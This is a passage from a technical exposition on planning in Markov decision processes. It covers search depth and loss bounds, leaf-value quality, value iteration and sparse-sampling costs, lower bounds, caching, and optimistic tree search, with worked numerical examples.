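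This calculation overestimates the number of backups needed, for two reasons. It uses L for the change made by the first sweep, but that change is at most 1 when the sweep starts from zero, so 22 backups are enough to bring the residual down to 0.1. The general conversion also includes a factor of 2 that isn't needed when starting from zero. With both corrections, a value gap of 0.1 takes 44 backups.

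### Deeper search can be worse on the way to being better

These depths are guarantees for the worst environment, and the loss in a particular environment can be quite different. In the corridor, the planner loses 0.19 at every depth from 1 to 5 and nothing at depth 6. At depth 5, the bound for zero leaf values is 5.9. If the planner knows that no state in this problem is worth more than 1, the bound falls to 0.59, still about three times the actual loss.

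In a modified version of the example, Left still gives a reward of 0.4 immediately, but it also gives a reward of 0.9 on the eighth step. That later reward is worth $0.9 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.43$ at the start, so Left is worth 0.83 in total and becomes the better choice.

| Depth | Estimate for Left | Estimate for Right | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.40 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.40 | 0.59 | Right | 0.24 |
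| 8 or more | 0.83 | 0.59 | Left | 0 |

Searching six steps ahead instead of five makes the planner choose badly, even though it has a perfect model and computes everything exactly. Its choice at depth 5 was right only by luck, because it missed a reward on each side. Its estimate of the starting state's value still improves with depth, from 0.40 to 0.59 to the correct 0.83. The contraction argument guarantees that the value estimates approach V* and that the worst possible loss shrinks, but not that a deeper search always chooses at least as well as a shallower one.

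In a more regular case, Chatterjee and colleagues model the recovery of an overfished stock. The population has four levels, and each season the manager can harvest, harvest less, do nothing, or import a larger or smaller number of fish. Costs depend on the population and the action, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy imports fish when the stock is almost extinct, imports fewer at the next level and does nothing at the third. In simulations of 200,000 recoveries at each horizon, the loss shrank as the horizon grew, and a horizon of at least 8 was needed to match the optimum. The highest cost in a season is 450, so the bound at depth 8 still allows a loss of about 1,900. With a horizon of 1, the planner harvests from the nearly extinct population because that action has the lowest cost that season, and the stock never recovers.

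### What better leaf values are worth

The bound multiplies the leaf error by $\gamma^H$, so a planner can trade one for the other. Halving the leaf error has the same effect as adding $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ levels of search, which is 6.6 levels at γ = 0.9 and 69 levels at γ = 0.99. Since every level multiplies the size of a complete search tree, a modest improvement in the evaluator can replace a very large amount of search. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, 2022) calls the choice of $V_0$ a critical issue even though its effect vanishes exponentially with depth.

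*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) uses a bound of this type to argue that an H-step search tolerates errors in a learned value function better than a one-step choice does. How well it tolerates them depends on their pattern as well as their size. Adding the same constant to every leaf value changes no decision, because every complete path ends at depth H and gains the same amount. The $\eta$ in the general bound can therefore be half the spread between the largest and smallest errors.

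This observation tightens some older bounds. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) covers agents that can't see the state directly and plan over probabilities of states instead. It shows that if the leaf values all lie on the same side of V* and within $\epsilon$ of it, a one-step planner loses at most $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $11\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Shifting all the leaf values by $\epsilon/2$ toward V* first lowers the factor from 11 to 9.

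Leaf values can also come from an existing policy, such as a simple rule that an engineer trusts. Let $V_0$ be the exact value of following that policy. One backup never lowers these values, because the planner can always choose the policy's action. The proof for zero leaf values therefore applies unchanged, and the loss is at most $\gamma^H\eta$, with no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives the depth that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1.

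| Largest leaf error | Any errors, γ = 0.9 | Known policy, γ = 0.9 | Any errors, γ = 0.99 | Known policy, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 22 | 757 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 16 | 688 | 161 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 9 | 619 | 92 |

Search can work better with the exact values of a plain policy than with a more accurate evaluator whose errors are erratic. At γ = 0.99, the planner needs to look 230 steps ahead when it uses the exact values of a policy that is 1 short of the optimum, and 619 steps when it uses arbitrary leaf values that are off by only 0.25. The policy's values must be exact, because estimating them from a few simulated runs brings back some of the erratic error.

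### When a finite depth is exactly optimal

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a deep enough search is exactly optimal. Let $g$ be the smallest positive action gap, which is the smallest loss in value from any wrong choice, and let $M$ be the largest optimal value. With zero leaf values and no negative rewards, an H-step search underestimates each action's value by between 0 and $\gamma^H M$. Once $\gamma^H M$ is smaller than $g$, every optimal action scores higher than every wrong one. In the original corridor, $g$ is 0.19 and $M$ is 1, so search is guaranteed to be optimal from depth 16 on, though it is actually optimal from depth 6. In the version with the late reward for Left, the guarantee starts at depth 14 and the actual threshold is 8.

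Tasks that always end within N steps are simpler, because a search of depth N covers them completely. Accurate leaf values also help. For instance, a one-step planner chooses Right at the start of the original corridor if its leaf values are within 0.1 of V*, because the lowest value it can compute for Right is 0.50 and the highest for Left is 0.49.

No single depth is guaranteed to be exactly optimal for a whole family of environments, because the family may contain arbitrarily small action gaps. Planners also rarely have access to $g$. Siddig and colleagues describe a procedure from earlier work on MDPs that does not need it. The planner lengthens the horizon one step at a time, eliminates actions that can no longer be optimal, and stops when one is left. If the only information about the corridor is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the planner must allow for unseen future rewards worth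 up to $10 \times 0.9^H$. The search then correctly favors Right from depth 6 but cannot rule out Left until depth 38, so most of it only confirms that choice.

Siddig and colleagues consider the procedure too computationally demanding for their problems, which have continuous decisions. They use a test that needs less computation and accepts a horizon when the first decision stays the same over a chosen number of further steps. In the corridor, this test with four further steps would accept a depth of 1, because the planner recommends Left at every depth from 1 to 5.

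Operations researchers face the same question when data rather than computing limits the horizon, as when a factory can plan production only as far ahead as its demand forecasts go. *Rolling Planning Horizons* uses a standard model in which a firm decides how much to produce in each period. It gives a tight bound on the error from stopping at period T, equal to the value of perfect information about everything after T. The horizon is long enough when that value is low, but better forecasts of later demand may be worth paying for when it is high. *Decision Roll and Horizon Roll Processes* gives loss bounds for two ways of recomputing decisions in discounted MDPs as later data arrive.

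### Without discounting

Everything so far relies on a discount factor below 1. Discounting reduces the loss from missing a distant reward, though it doesn't help a planner find one. At γ = 1, the reward at the end of the corridor is worth 1 and a planner that takes Left loses 0.6, however long the corridor is. A backup still never increases the largest error, but it might not reduce it.

Without discounting, the gap can still shrink to zero with depth if the environment restarts at random. Suppose that at every step, whatever the state and action, there is a 10% chance that the process restarts from one fixed distribution of states. Two futures that began with different actions become indistinguishable after the first restart, and the chance of no restart in H steps is $0.9^H$. The chance of a restart plays the role of $1-\gamma$. The usual objective without discounting is the long-run average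 reward per step. With zero leaf values and rewards between 0 and 1, a planner falls short of the best average by at most $0.9^H$, so a depth of 44 limits the loss to about 0.01 per step. This bound equals the discounted bound for γ = 0.9 divided by 10, the average number of steps between restarts.

A Doeblin coefficient measures this kind of forgetting. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* shows that the coefficient acts much like a discount factor in the error bound, including when rewards and transitions change over time. Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre also prove geometric convergence for average reward under suitable conditions.

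A condition like this has to hold under every policy, and many systems fail it. A badly managed queue, for example, can grow without limit. *Average cost optimal control under weak ergodicity hypotheses* (Arapostathis and Borkar, 2019) assumes only that some policy keeps the system stable and that the cost of being in a state grows in proportion to the extra future cost of starting there. Queues in which waiting customers sometimes give up are one example. When the immediate cost is always a sizeable fraction of the extra future cost, even a planner with a short horizon can't overlook a bad state. The paper proves that, under this condition, the replanning policy keeps the long-run average cost finite from some finite depth onward. With further conditions on the costs and on how the process mixes under those policies, the average cost converges to the optimum as the depth grows.

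Control engineers often prove stability separately even when costs are discounted, since a policy can have a small discounted loss and still never reach its target. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) has a theorem that guarantees both stability and a limit on the loss of performance. Both guarantees depend on the discount factor, the horizon and the difference between the model and the real system.

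Undiscounted tasks of a fixed length N need no such condition, but the gap shrinks more slowly with depth. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a planner that stores a value table for every H-th step of the task and searches over the steps in between. If computing each table adds an error of at most $e$, the resulting policy loses at most $2Ne/H$. For a task of 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the bound is 20 at depth 1, 2 at depth 10 and 0.4 at depth 50. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times the depth, whereas a discounted planner at γ = 0.9 needs only 22 extra levels for the same reduction.

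When none of these conditions holds, no fixed search depth guarantees a small gap. Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove this in *Capability-Gated Planning* for a planner that runs scientific experiments. The planner must identify a hidden bit with a required confidence at the lowest total cost. It can use a cheap measurement that is right only slightly more than half the time, or build an instrument that reveals the bit exactly. Building the instrument takes a chain of steps that provide no information about the bit. For planners that rank actions by the information obtainable within H steps, relative to cost, Hassoon and Dredze make this chain H+1 steps long. The instrument's benefit then lies beyond the planner's horizon, so any measurement that gives even a little information ranks above the first construction step. The planner never starts to build and has to reach the required confidence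 with the cheap measurement alone.

Suppose H is 5 and every action costs 1. Building and using the instrument costs 7. If the noisy measurement is right 51% of the time, reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 measurements on average. If it is right 50.1% of the time, it takes about 560,000. The ratio between the planner's cost and the best possible cost therefore grows without limit as the measurement's accuracy approaches 50%.

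The theorem depends on fixing the depth before choosing the environment. For every depth there is an environment in which a planner with that depth fails, but a planner with a depth of 7 solves the example above. Wang and colleagues' statement that planners succeed with enough lookahead can likewise be true of each environment separately while no single depth is enough for all of them. In a discounted MDP with bounded rewards, one depth is enough for the whole family. Hassoon and Dredze's problems have no discount, and instruments stay built, so the effects of an early decision never fade as they would under a mixing condition.

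Occasional random actions would eventually complete the chain in the basic problem, but they aren't reliable, because Hassoon and Dredze can make the expected cost of finding the right construction projects as large as they like by adding useless ones. They designed the problems to defeat a particular class of planners, which excludes any planner whose learned score already favours useful instruments. They do not claim that real research often contains long chains of this kind.

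Hassoon and Dredze address this with a better leaf value. Their planner, CG-Plan, estimates the cost remaining beyond the search by adding the cost of the missing instruments to the cost of the experiments that would still be necessary afterward. They tested it on simulated circuits in which finding the answer required two construction steps costing 3 each, with a budget of 30. CG-Plan reported the correct answer in all 100 circuits at an average cost of 9.2. A planner that maximised the information from its next experiment spent its whole budget on measurements and did not reach the required confidence in any circuit. Hassoon and Dredze wrote CG-Plan's estimate by hand for problems in which the planner knows exactly which instrument enables which measurement, so the test doesn't show how well a planner would do if it had to learn those dependencies.

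## What a complete or randomly sampled search tree costs

At γ = 0.9 and with zero leaf values, looking 44 steps ahead guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. A planner can look that far by sweeping a table of all the states 44 times or by building a tree 44 levels deep from the current state. The computation for the table depends heavily on the number of states and hardly at all on the accuracy, while the computation for the tree depends heavily on the accuracy and hardly at all on the number of states.

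### Sweeping a table

A sweep of value iteration uses every entry in the table of transition probabilities, so it takes about S²A operations. With 1,000 states and ten actions, 44 sweeps take 440 million operations, or about a second on an ordinary laptop. With a million states, they take $4.4 \times 10^{14}$. A sweep takes far fewer operations when each action has only a few possible outcomes, and only SA in a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one.

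The number of sweeps doesn't depend on the size of the table. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Complexity bounds for approximately solving discounted MDPs by value iterations*, prove that value iteration from zero finds a policy with a value gap of at most ε within

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(R/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

sweeps. Here R is the reward spread. It compares the best immediate reward in each state, and equals the highest of these minus the lowest. With R = 1, the formula gives the 44 and 688 steps of the previous section. If ε, γ and R stay fixed, the total work is at most a constant times S²A, whatever the individual probabilities and rewards are. Computer scientists call this strongly polynomial time. Accuracy is cheap here, since halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 51 sweeps instead of 44.

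A planner can often stop earlier. Feinberg and He's algorithm stops when the largest and smallest changes in state value during the last sweep differ by at most ε(1−γ)/γ, because an equal change in every state affects no decision. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.011. In the corridor, the difference is 1 in the first sweep, 0.19 in the sixth and 0 in the seventh, so the algorithm stops after the seventh sweep with the right policy.

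The guarantee covers only near-optimal policies, because the difference in value between two actions can be arbitrarily small. Feinberg and He repeat an example in which an agent chooses once between a reward of 1−g now, with nothing afterwards, and a reward of 1 at every step starting from the next one. At γ = 0.5, the second option is worth exactly 1, so it is better by g. After k sweeps, its estimate is $1-0.5^{k-1}$, and value iteration prefers the first option until $0.5^{k-1}$ drops below g. That takes 21 sweeps if g is a millionth and 41 if it is a trillionth, although the problem has three states in both cases. Eight sweeps are enough to keep the loss to at most 0.01 for any g, because by then value iteration chooses wrongly only when g is below 0.01.

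Policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's exact value and improving the policy, finds the exact optimum in strongly polynomial time for a fixed γ, but its worst-case bound is large. With 1,000 states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the bound from the formula that Feinberg and He quote is 216,000 rounds of about a billion operations each. Policy iteration usually stops far sooner.

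Feinberg and He also give a sharper bound for environments in which different choices can lead to the same states. For the previous section's environment, which restarts at random with a 10% chance at each step, the bound falls from 44 sweeps to 23. Computing the exact overlap requires comparing every state-action pair with every other, which for 1,000 states and ten actions takes about 100 times as long as solving the problem. A cruder estimate is good enough in this case and takes about as long as one sweep.

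### A complete tree for every decision

In a deterministic environment, a complete tree of depth H has $A^H$ leaves. Putting in the depth that guarantees a loss of ε, and ignoring the rounding to whole levels, gives

$$A^H \approx \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)^{\ln A/\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

For fixed A and γ, the work grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{\ln A/\ln(1/\gamma)}$. At γ = 0.9, the exponent is 6.6 for two actions and 21.9 for ten, so halving ε multiplies the work by about 96 with two actions and by about 3.8 million with ten. At γ = 0.99, the exponent for two actions is 69, and halving ε multiplies the work by about $6 \times 10^{20}$.

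| Guaranteed loss at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps or levels | Leaves, two actions | Leaves, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{44}$ |
| 0.05 | 51 | $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{51}$ |
| 0.01 | 66 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{66}$ |

With two actions, the 44-level tree takes 35 trillion model calls. Forty-four sweeps of a deterministic table take 88 evaluations per state, so the tree takes less computation only if there are more than about 400 billion states. Forty yes-or-no variables are enough to produce a trillion states. But the sweeps produce an action for every state, while a tree search has to build another tree at the next step.

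Randomness makes a complete tree much larger, because the tree needs a branch for each possible next state as well as for each action. With two actions and two possible outcomes per action, a tree with 44 levels has $4^{44} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$ leaves. If any state can follow any other, the recursive search in *Online Planning* takes on the order of $(AS)^H$ steps. The running time then depends on the number of states $S$, so the tree loses its only advantage over the table.

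### Sampling the next states

Kearns and colleagues restore that advantage with an algorithm called sparse sampling. It needs only a generative model. To estimate the value of a state s with h steps to go, the algorithm does the following:

1. If h is 0, return 0.
2. For each action, call the generative model C times in s to get the reward and C random next states.
3. Estimate the value of each of these next states by the same procedure, with h−1 steps to go.
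4. Score each action by its reward plus γ times the average of its C estimates.
5. Return the highest score.

At the root, the planner takes the action with the highest score, then discards the tree and builds a new one in the next state. The tree has $(AC)^H$ leaves, so it is large even when $A$, $C$ and $H$ are small. With two actions, ten samples per action and six levels, it takes 67 million model calls, compared with 126 for the deterministic tree of the same depth.

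The number of states has dropped out because a backup needs only the average value of the next state. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the error of an average of C independent samples. For values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2C}}$$

with probability at least 1−ζ. With 1,000 samples at γ = 0.9, the average is within about 0.51 of the truth 99% of the time, whether there are ten possible next states or ten billion. Opinion polls work for the same reason, and a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. If a million next states are equally likely, 1,000 samples miss at least 99.9% of them. They give a terrible picture of the distribution but a decent estimate of the average.

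The estimates also have to be good throughout the tree at the same time. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. The proof in *Online Planning* takes this sum only over the states that the search visits, whose number depends on A, C and H. Summing over every state in the environment would bring S back into the cost, though only through its logarithm. The visited states are themselves random, and the bound would be invalid if their selection favoured bad estimates. It holds because the samples drawn in a state are independent of whatever led the search there.

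Finally, the errors have to stay small as they move up the tree. Suppose that each average over C samples is off by at most λ. If the estimates one level down are off by at most e, the estimates at this level are off by at most γ(λ + e). Repeating this from the leaves, where the error is at most 1/(1−γ), gives an error at the root of at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

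More samples shrink the first term and more depth shrinks the second.

The theorem of Kearns and colleagues turns this into a recipe. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's value gap is at most ε if

$$\lambda = \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \big(\lambda(1-\gamma)\big) \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left( 2H \ln \frac{AH}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} \right).$$

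The running time is on the order of $(AC)^H$. The sampling error λ must be small because the loss grows by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ) twice, first as sampling errors add up inside the tree and then as the agent repeats its mistakes at every step.

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, λ is 0.00025, the depth is 101 and C is about 8.6 trillion. The bound on the running time is about $10^{1337}$ operations. Sampling accounts for nearly all of it, since a plain two-action tree with 101 levels has only about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ leaves. The version of the theorem in *Online Planning* still gives a bound of more than $10^{1000}$. Kearns and colleagues remark that the algorithm seems practical only if γ is not too close to 1, but the recipe is impractical even at γ = 0.5, where the bound is about $10^{70}$. This much computation is certain to be enough, but smaller trees, which the theorem doesn't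 cover, may well choose good actions.

Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, with $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples per action at depth i. The averages are less accurate at deeper levels, but discounting cancels this exactly, so every level contributes equally to the error at the root. They say that this reduces the running time to its square root. In the example, multiplying the samples across levels gives about $10^{875}$. This saves less than taking the square root would, because the reduced sampling offsets only the $1/\lambda^2$ part of C and not its logarithmic factors. For a planner with a time limit, they suggest starting with a loose target for ε and tightening it until time runs out, which raises both C and H.

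When the state space is small enough to list, building a table takes far fewer samples than building a search tree. According to *Online Planning*, about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair are enough to build an approximate table whose solution is near-optimal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 per pair in the example, or 200 million in total for 1,000 states and two actions.

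### Why some exponential cost is unavoidable

No sampling scheme can avoid exponential computation in every environment. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree-shaped environment in which each action leads to a different child and every reward is zero except at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing above the leaves depends on where the reward is, so the planner can only find it by checking leaves.

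*Online Planning* uses a special leaf that gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. At γ = 0.9, such a leaf 43 levels down is worth 0.108 at the root, so a planner that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 can't ignore it. The notes round the depth up to 44, but the leaf is worth just under 0.1 there, so the argument needs a depth of 43. With two actions, there are 8.8 trillion leaves at that depth. A planner that makes no random choices has to rule out every leaf on one side of the root before it can safely choose the other side, which takes 4.4 trillion calls in the worst case. Random guessing reduces this by only a constant factor. So in deterministic environments, the complete tree's 35 trillion calls are within a factor of eight of the minimum for a planner that makes no random choices and offers the same guarantee.

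For random environments, a much wider gap remains between the computation planners use and the lower bound. For a fixed γ, the lower bound grows like a power of 1/ε. The computation used by sparse sampling grows like 1/ε raised to a power that increases with log(1/ε), so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of 1/ε. Kearns and colleagues left open which of the two is closer to the minimum computation needed.

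### When the optimal values follow a simple formula

The hidden leaf is hard to find because nothing along the path indicates where it is. Most real problems contain some clues, and researchers have tried for decades to capture them with features. In this approach, each state-action pair has a list of d numbers, and $Q^*$ is a weighted sum of them with the same weights everywhere. In chess, the features might be the number of each kind of piece, and the weights would be the value of each kind. The planner knows the features but not the weights.

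A few well-chosen measurements of $Q^*$ would reveal the weights without any search, but $Q^*(s,a)$ includes everything the best policy earns after taking $a$, so measuring it requires solving the planning problem. If the task has a fixed number of steps $N$, the planner can instead fit the weights for the last step first, use them to estimate the values one step earlier, and continue backward. Weisz and colleagues prove that this works, but in their analysis the fitting error can grow by a factor of $2+\sqrt{2d}$ at each step. With ten features, that factor is about 6.5 per step and 130 million over ten steps, and the planner has to draw enough samples to offset this growth.

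They also prove that any planner that guarantees a loss of at most about 0.07 on every such task needs a number of calls that is exponential in d or in N, whichever gives the smaller number. For discounted problems, the number of calls is exponential in d.

In the environments used to prove this, one secret action is the best choice in every state, and it gives a reward and ends the task. Any other action gives nothing and leads one level deeper into a tree, where the reward for the secret action is smaller. The wrong actions can give a reward only at the last level. In a 50-step task, they do so with a probability below one in 1.9 billion, even though the secret action is much better than the rest at the start. The planner can wait for these rare rewards or try the actions one by one. Trying them takes too long because there are exponentially many, each with a feature vector nearly perpendicular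 to all the others.

This proof would fail with ten actions, since the planner could try them all. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, therefore use a different problem, in which the agent must guess more than three quarters of the bits in a secret string. It changes its guess a little at a time, and each failed guess lowers the reward it can still earn. The simulator gives almost no sign of progress until a guess is close enough. Planning then takes exponentially many simulator calls once the number of actions reaches the smaller of $d^{1/4}$ and $N^{1/2}$, ignoring constants. For $d = 10{,}000$ features and $N = 100$ steps, that is ten actions. Their proof covers tasks of fixed length and does not directly carry over to discounted ones.

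If the number of actions A is fixed and the optimal state values are linear in the features, the 2021 paper gives a cost polynomial in $(dN/\epsilon)^A$. Because A is in the exponent, this quantity is a million for two actions and $10^{30}$ for ten when d = N = 10 and ε = 0.1. If $Q^*$ is linear instead, the proof requires deterministic transitions, and the case with random transitions is open. If transitions and rewards are both deterministic, about d simulated runs are enough for any number of actions, because each run removes one dimension from the set of weights that are still possible.

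Real features rarely fit exactly. The lecture notes RL Theory's *Limits of query-efficient planning* consider features that are off by up to some error η and a planner that has to guarantee a loss of at most ε. In the worst case, the number of calls is at least on the order of

$$\exp\left(\frac{d\,\eta^2}{32\,\epsilon^2}\right).$$

With 1,000 features and η = 0.01, a guarantee of ε = 0.01 takes around $4 \times 10^{13}$ calls. At ε = 0.32, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the error of the features, the lower bound on calls is close to 1 and therefore uninformative. A planner with imperfect features may therefore have to accept a loss well above the features' error. This is a weaker guarantee than near-optimality for any ε, the guarantee Wang and colleagues have in mind.

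### Searching each state only once

Much of a complete tree is repetition. Kearns and colleagues suggest caching, which merges nodes that represent the same state at the same level and keeps only one subtree for them. In the corridor, this cuts the six-level tree from 126 calls to 22 and the 44-level tree from 35 trillion to 98. They say the guarantee for sparse sampling still holds with caching, which isn't obvious because the algorithm relies on fresh random samples.

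Caching can save many calls even when deeper searches keep reaching new states. Suppose a robot on an open floor can move one square in any of four directions. A 44-level tree takes about $4 \times 10^{26}$ calls without caching. But after t moves the robot can only be on one of $(t+1)^2$ squares, so with caching the search takes 117,480 calls.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* uses an algorithm of this kind that also handles random transitions if their probabilities are known. A forward pass lists the states that the agent can reach at each of the next H steps, and a backward pass then backs up their values, starting from the last step. This is essentially value iteration restricted to the reachable states. The computation is proportional to the number of states on the lists. No list can be longer than S, so the search never takes much more computation than H sweeps of the table.

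Caching doesn't help when different paths never lead to the same state. For Wang and colleagues' agent, two different lines of reasoning produce different states even if they reach the same conclusion. A planner could merge these states only if it could tell that their differences don't matter.

The same paper also saves work between decisions by combining lookahead with stored values. It builds on real-time dynamic programming, in which an agent performs a task repeatedly and updates the stored values only of the states it visits. All the values start at their highest possible level and can only fall. If the agent does badly in an episode, some of the values that led to its poor choices will, on average, fall. Since they can't fall forever, the total loss over all episodes has a limit.

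The lookahead version, h-step real-time dynamic programming, uses the previous section's scheme of storing values only for every H-th step. For a task of N steps, the total loss over any number of episodes is at most

$$9\,S\,N\left(\frac{N}{H}-1\right)\ln\frac{3}{\zeta}$$

with probability at least 1−ζ. The formula reflects the N/H − 1 tables that the agent has to correct, each with S entries that can fall by at most N. The table below shows the bound for 1,000 states, 100 steps and ζ = 0.01, and the number of episodes after which it is better than the trivial limit of 100 per episode.

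| Lookahead depth | Bound on total loss | Episodes before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 million | 5.1 million |
| 10 | 46 million | 460,000 |
| 50 | 5.1 million | 51,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At depth 100, the search covers the whole task and does not use the stored values. Increasing the depth from 1 to 10 makes the bound 11 times smaller, but the agent has to search further at every step of every episode. If the number of reachable states doubles with each step, a 10-step search covers about 2,000 states and a 20-step search about two million. The extra depth is most worthwhile when avoiding mistakes in the real environment matters more than saving computation, or when few states are within reach.

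## Searching the most promising branches first

Searching a complete tree uses as much computation on a plan that goes wrong at the first step as on one that earns the maximum reward at every step. An optimistic planner extends one plan at a time, always the one whose total reward could still turn out highest. It may look 40 steps ahead on one branch and two steps ahead on another. In favourable environments this cuts trillions of model calls to fewer than a hundred, but in unfavourable ones it saves almost nothing.

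### Which plan to extend next

In a deterministic environment, a plan is a list of actions. Suppose the planner has simulated a plan for d steps and collected a discounted reward of u. No later reward can exceed 1, so the best way to complete the plan is worth at most

$$b = u + \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

It is worth at least u, because no reward is negative. Leurent and Maillard (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, set out the algorithm that Hren and Munos built on these two bounds in 2008:

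1. Start with the empty plan, whose upper bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Pick the unextended plan with the highest upper bound b.
3. Call the model once for each action to extend this plan by one step, and compute u and b for each new plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of model calls runs out.
5. Return the first action of the plan with the highest u.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one expansion. The planner searches optimistically, using b, and makes its final choice cautiously, using u, because a barely tested plan has a high b but a low u.

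The upper bound can also be written as $1/(1-\gamma)$ minus $\gamma^t(1-r_t)$ for every step t taken so far. So the planner always extends the plan that has given up the least reward. At γ = 0.9, the search in the corridor begins like this:

| Expansion | Plans it extends | Their bound | Bound one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The empty plan | 10 | 9.4 for Left, 9.0 for Right |
| 2 | Left | 9.4 | 8.5 |
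| 3 | Right | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 4 and 5 | Two-step plans that start with Left | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 6 and 7 | Two-step plans that start with Right | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 8 to 11 | Three-step plans that start with Left | 7.7 | 7.0 |

The planner keeps expanding plans level by level, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes one plan from another. Through the 47th expansion it would return Left, whose u is 0.4. The 48th extends a five-step plan that starts with Right, and the sixth step earns the reward of 1. The plan's bound stays at 5.9, because it already assumed the maximum reward for that step. Its u rises to 0.59, and from then on the planner returns Right. The 48 expansions take 96 model calls, against 126 for the complete six-step tree, so optimism has gained very little here.

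### Counting the plans that stay close to optimal

How much optimism gains depends on how many plans look good for a long time. Let $V(a)$ be the value of following the h-step plan $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Call the plan near-optimal if

$$V^* - V(a) \le \frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}.$$

The near-optimal branching factor κ (kappa), which lies between 1 and the number of actions, A, is the rate at which the number of such plans grows with h. If that number is roughly proportional to $\kappa^h$, each extra step multiplies it by about κ.

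The first step in proving that κ determines the loss is to show that the planner only extends plans whose value $V(a)$ is within $\gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. One of the unextended plans is always the beginning of an optimal plan, so its upper bound is at least $V^*$. The planner picks the plan with the highest upper bound, so that plan's bound is also at least $V^*$. The bound exceeds the plan's u by $\gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$, so u is at least $V^* - \gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$, and $V(a)$ is never below u.

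The same inequality bounds the loss. If the longest plan the planner has extended has d steps, that plan's u is at least $V^* - \gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. The planner returns the first action of a plan whose u is at least that high, so the action gap is at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$.

It remains to find out how large d must be after n expansions. If there are at most $C\kappa^h$ near-optimal plans of each length h, then n cannot exceed $C(1 + \kappa + \dots + \kappa^d)$. For κ above 1, this makes d at least about $\ln n/\ln\kappa$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

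$$\text{loss} \approx n^{-\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln\kappa}, \qquad n \approx \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The same formula, with A in place of κ, holds for uniform search, which fills the tree level by level. The table shows the effect at γ = 0.9.

| Branching factor | Exponent of 1/ε | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | × 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | × 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | × 14 |
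| 2 | 6.6 | × 96 |
| 10 | 21.9 | × 3.8 million |

With ten actions, uniform search is always in the last row. An optimistic planner might be in any row, and it doesn't need that row as an input. For the same number of expanded nodes, it searches at least as deep as the uniform planner, because a tree is shallowest when its levels fill up one after another.

The loss in these formulas is the action gap of a single decision. A value gap of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 therefore requires an action gap of 0.01, and the longest plan must then have 66 steps.

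The best case is the agent on a ledge, which earns 1 for each safe step and nothing after its first mistake. The safe plan's bound never drops below 10, while every other plan's bound drops as soon as it includes a mistake. Since only one action is safe at each step, the planner expands only the nodes along the safe plan. After 44 expansions, or 88 model calls, the planner's action gap is guaranteed to be below 0.1. A complete two-action tree of that depth takes 35 trillion calls. Here κ is 1, and the guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially with the number of expansions.

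At the other extreme, every action earns the same reward, so every plan is optimal and κ equals A. All branches then look equally promising, and the planner searches uniformly. *Optimistic Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Buşoniu and Munos, 2012) shows that no planner can do better in the worst case, using an argument like the one with the hidden leaf.

Planning can take a lot of computation even when κ is 1, because the constant C can be enormous. On the machine whose two buttons give rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, κ is 1 because a plan with wrong presses early on eventually falls out of the near-optimal set. But at γ = 0.9, a plan can contain any presses in its last 43 steps and remain near-optimal, so there are at least 8.8 trillion near-optimal plans at every longer length. The planner returns the right button from its first expansion onwards, but its error bound shrinks about as slowly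 as that of uniform search until it is close to 0.1.

### Searching a graph instead of a tree

The corridor is also a bad case. Both actions have the same effect inside it, so every plan that starts with Right is optimal and κ is 2. The planner returns Right after 48 expansions, but it can't rule out Left until it has extended every plan that starts with Left to 38 steps, which takes 137 billion expansions of those plans alone.

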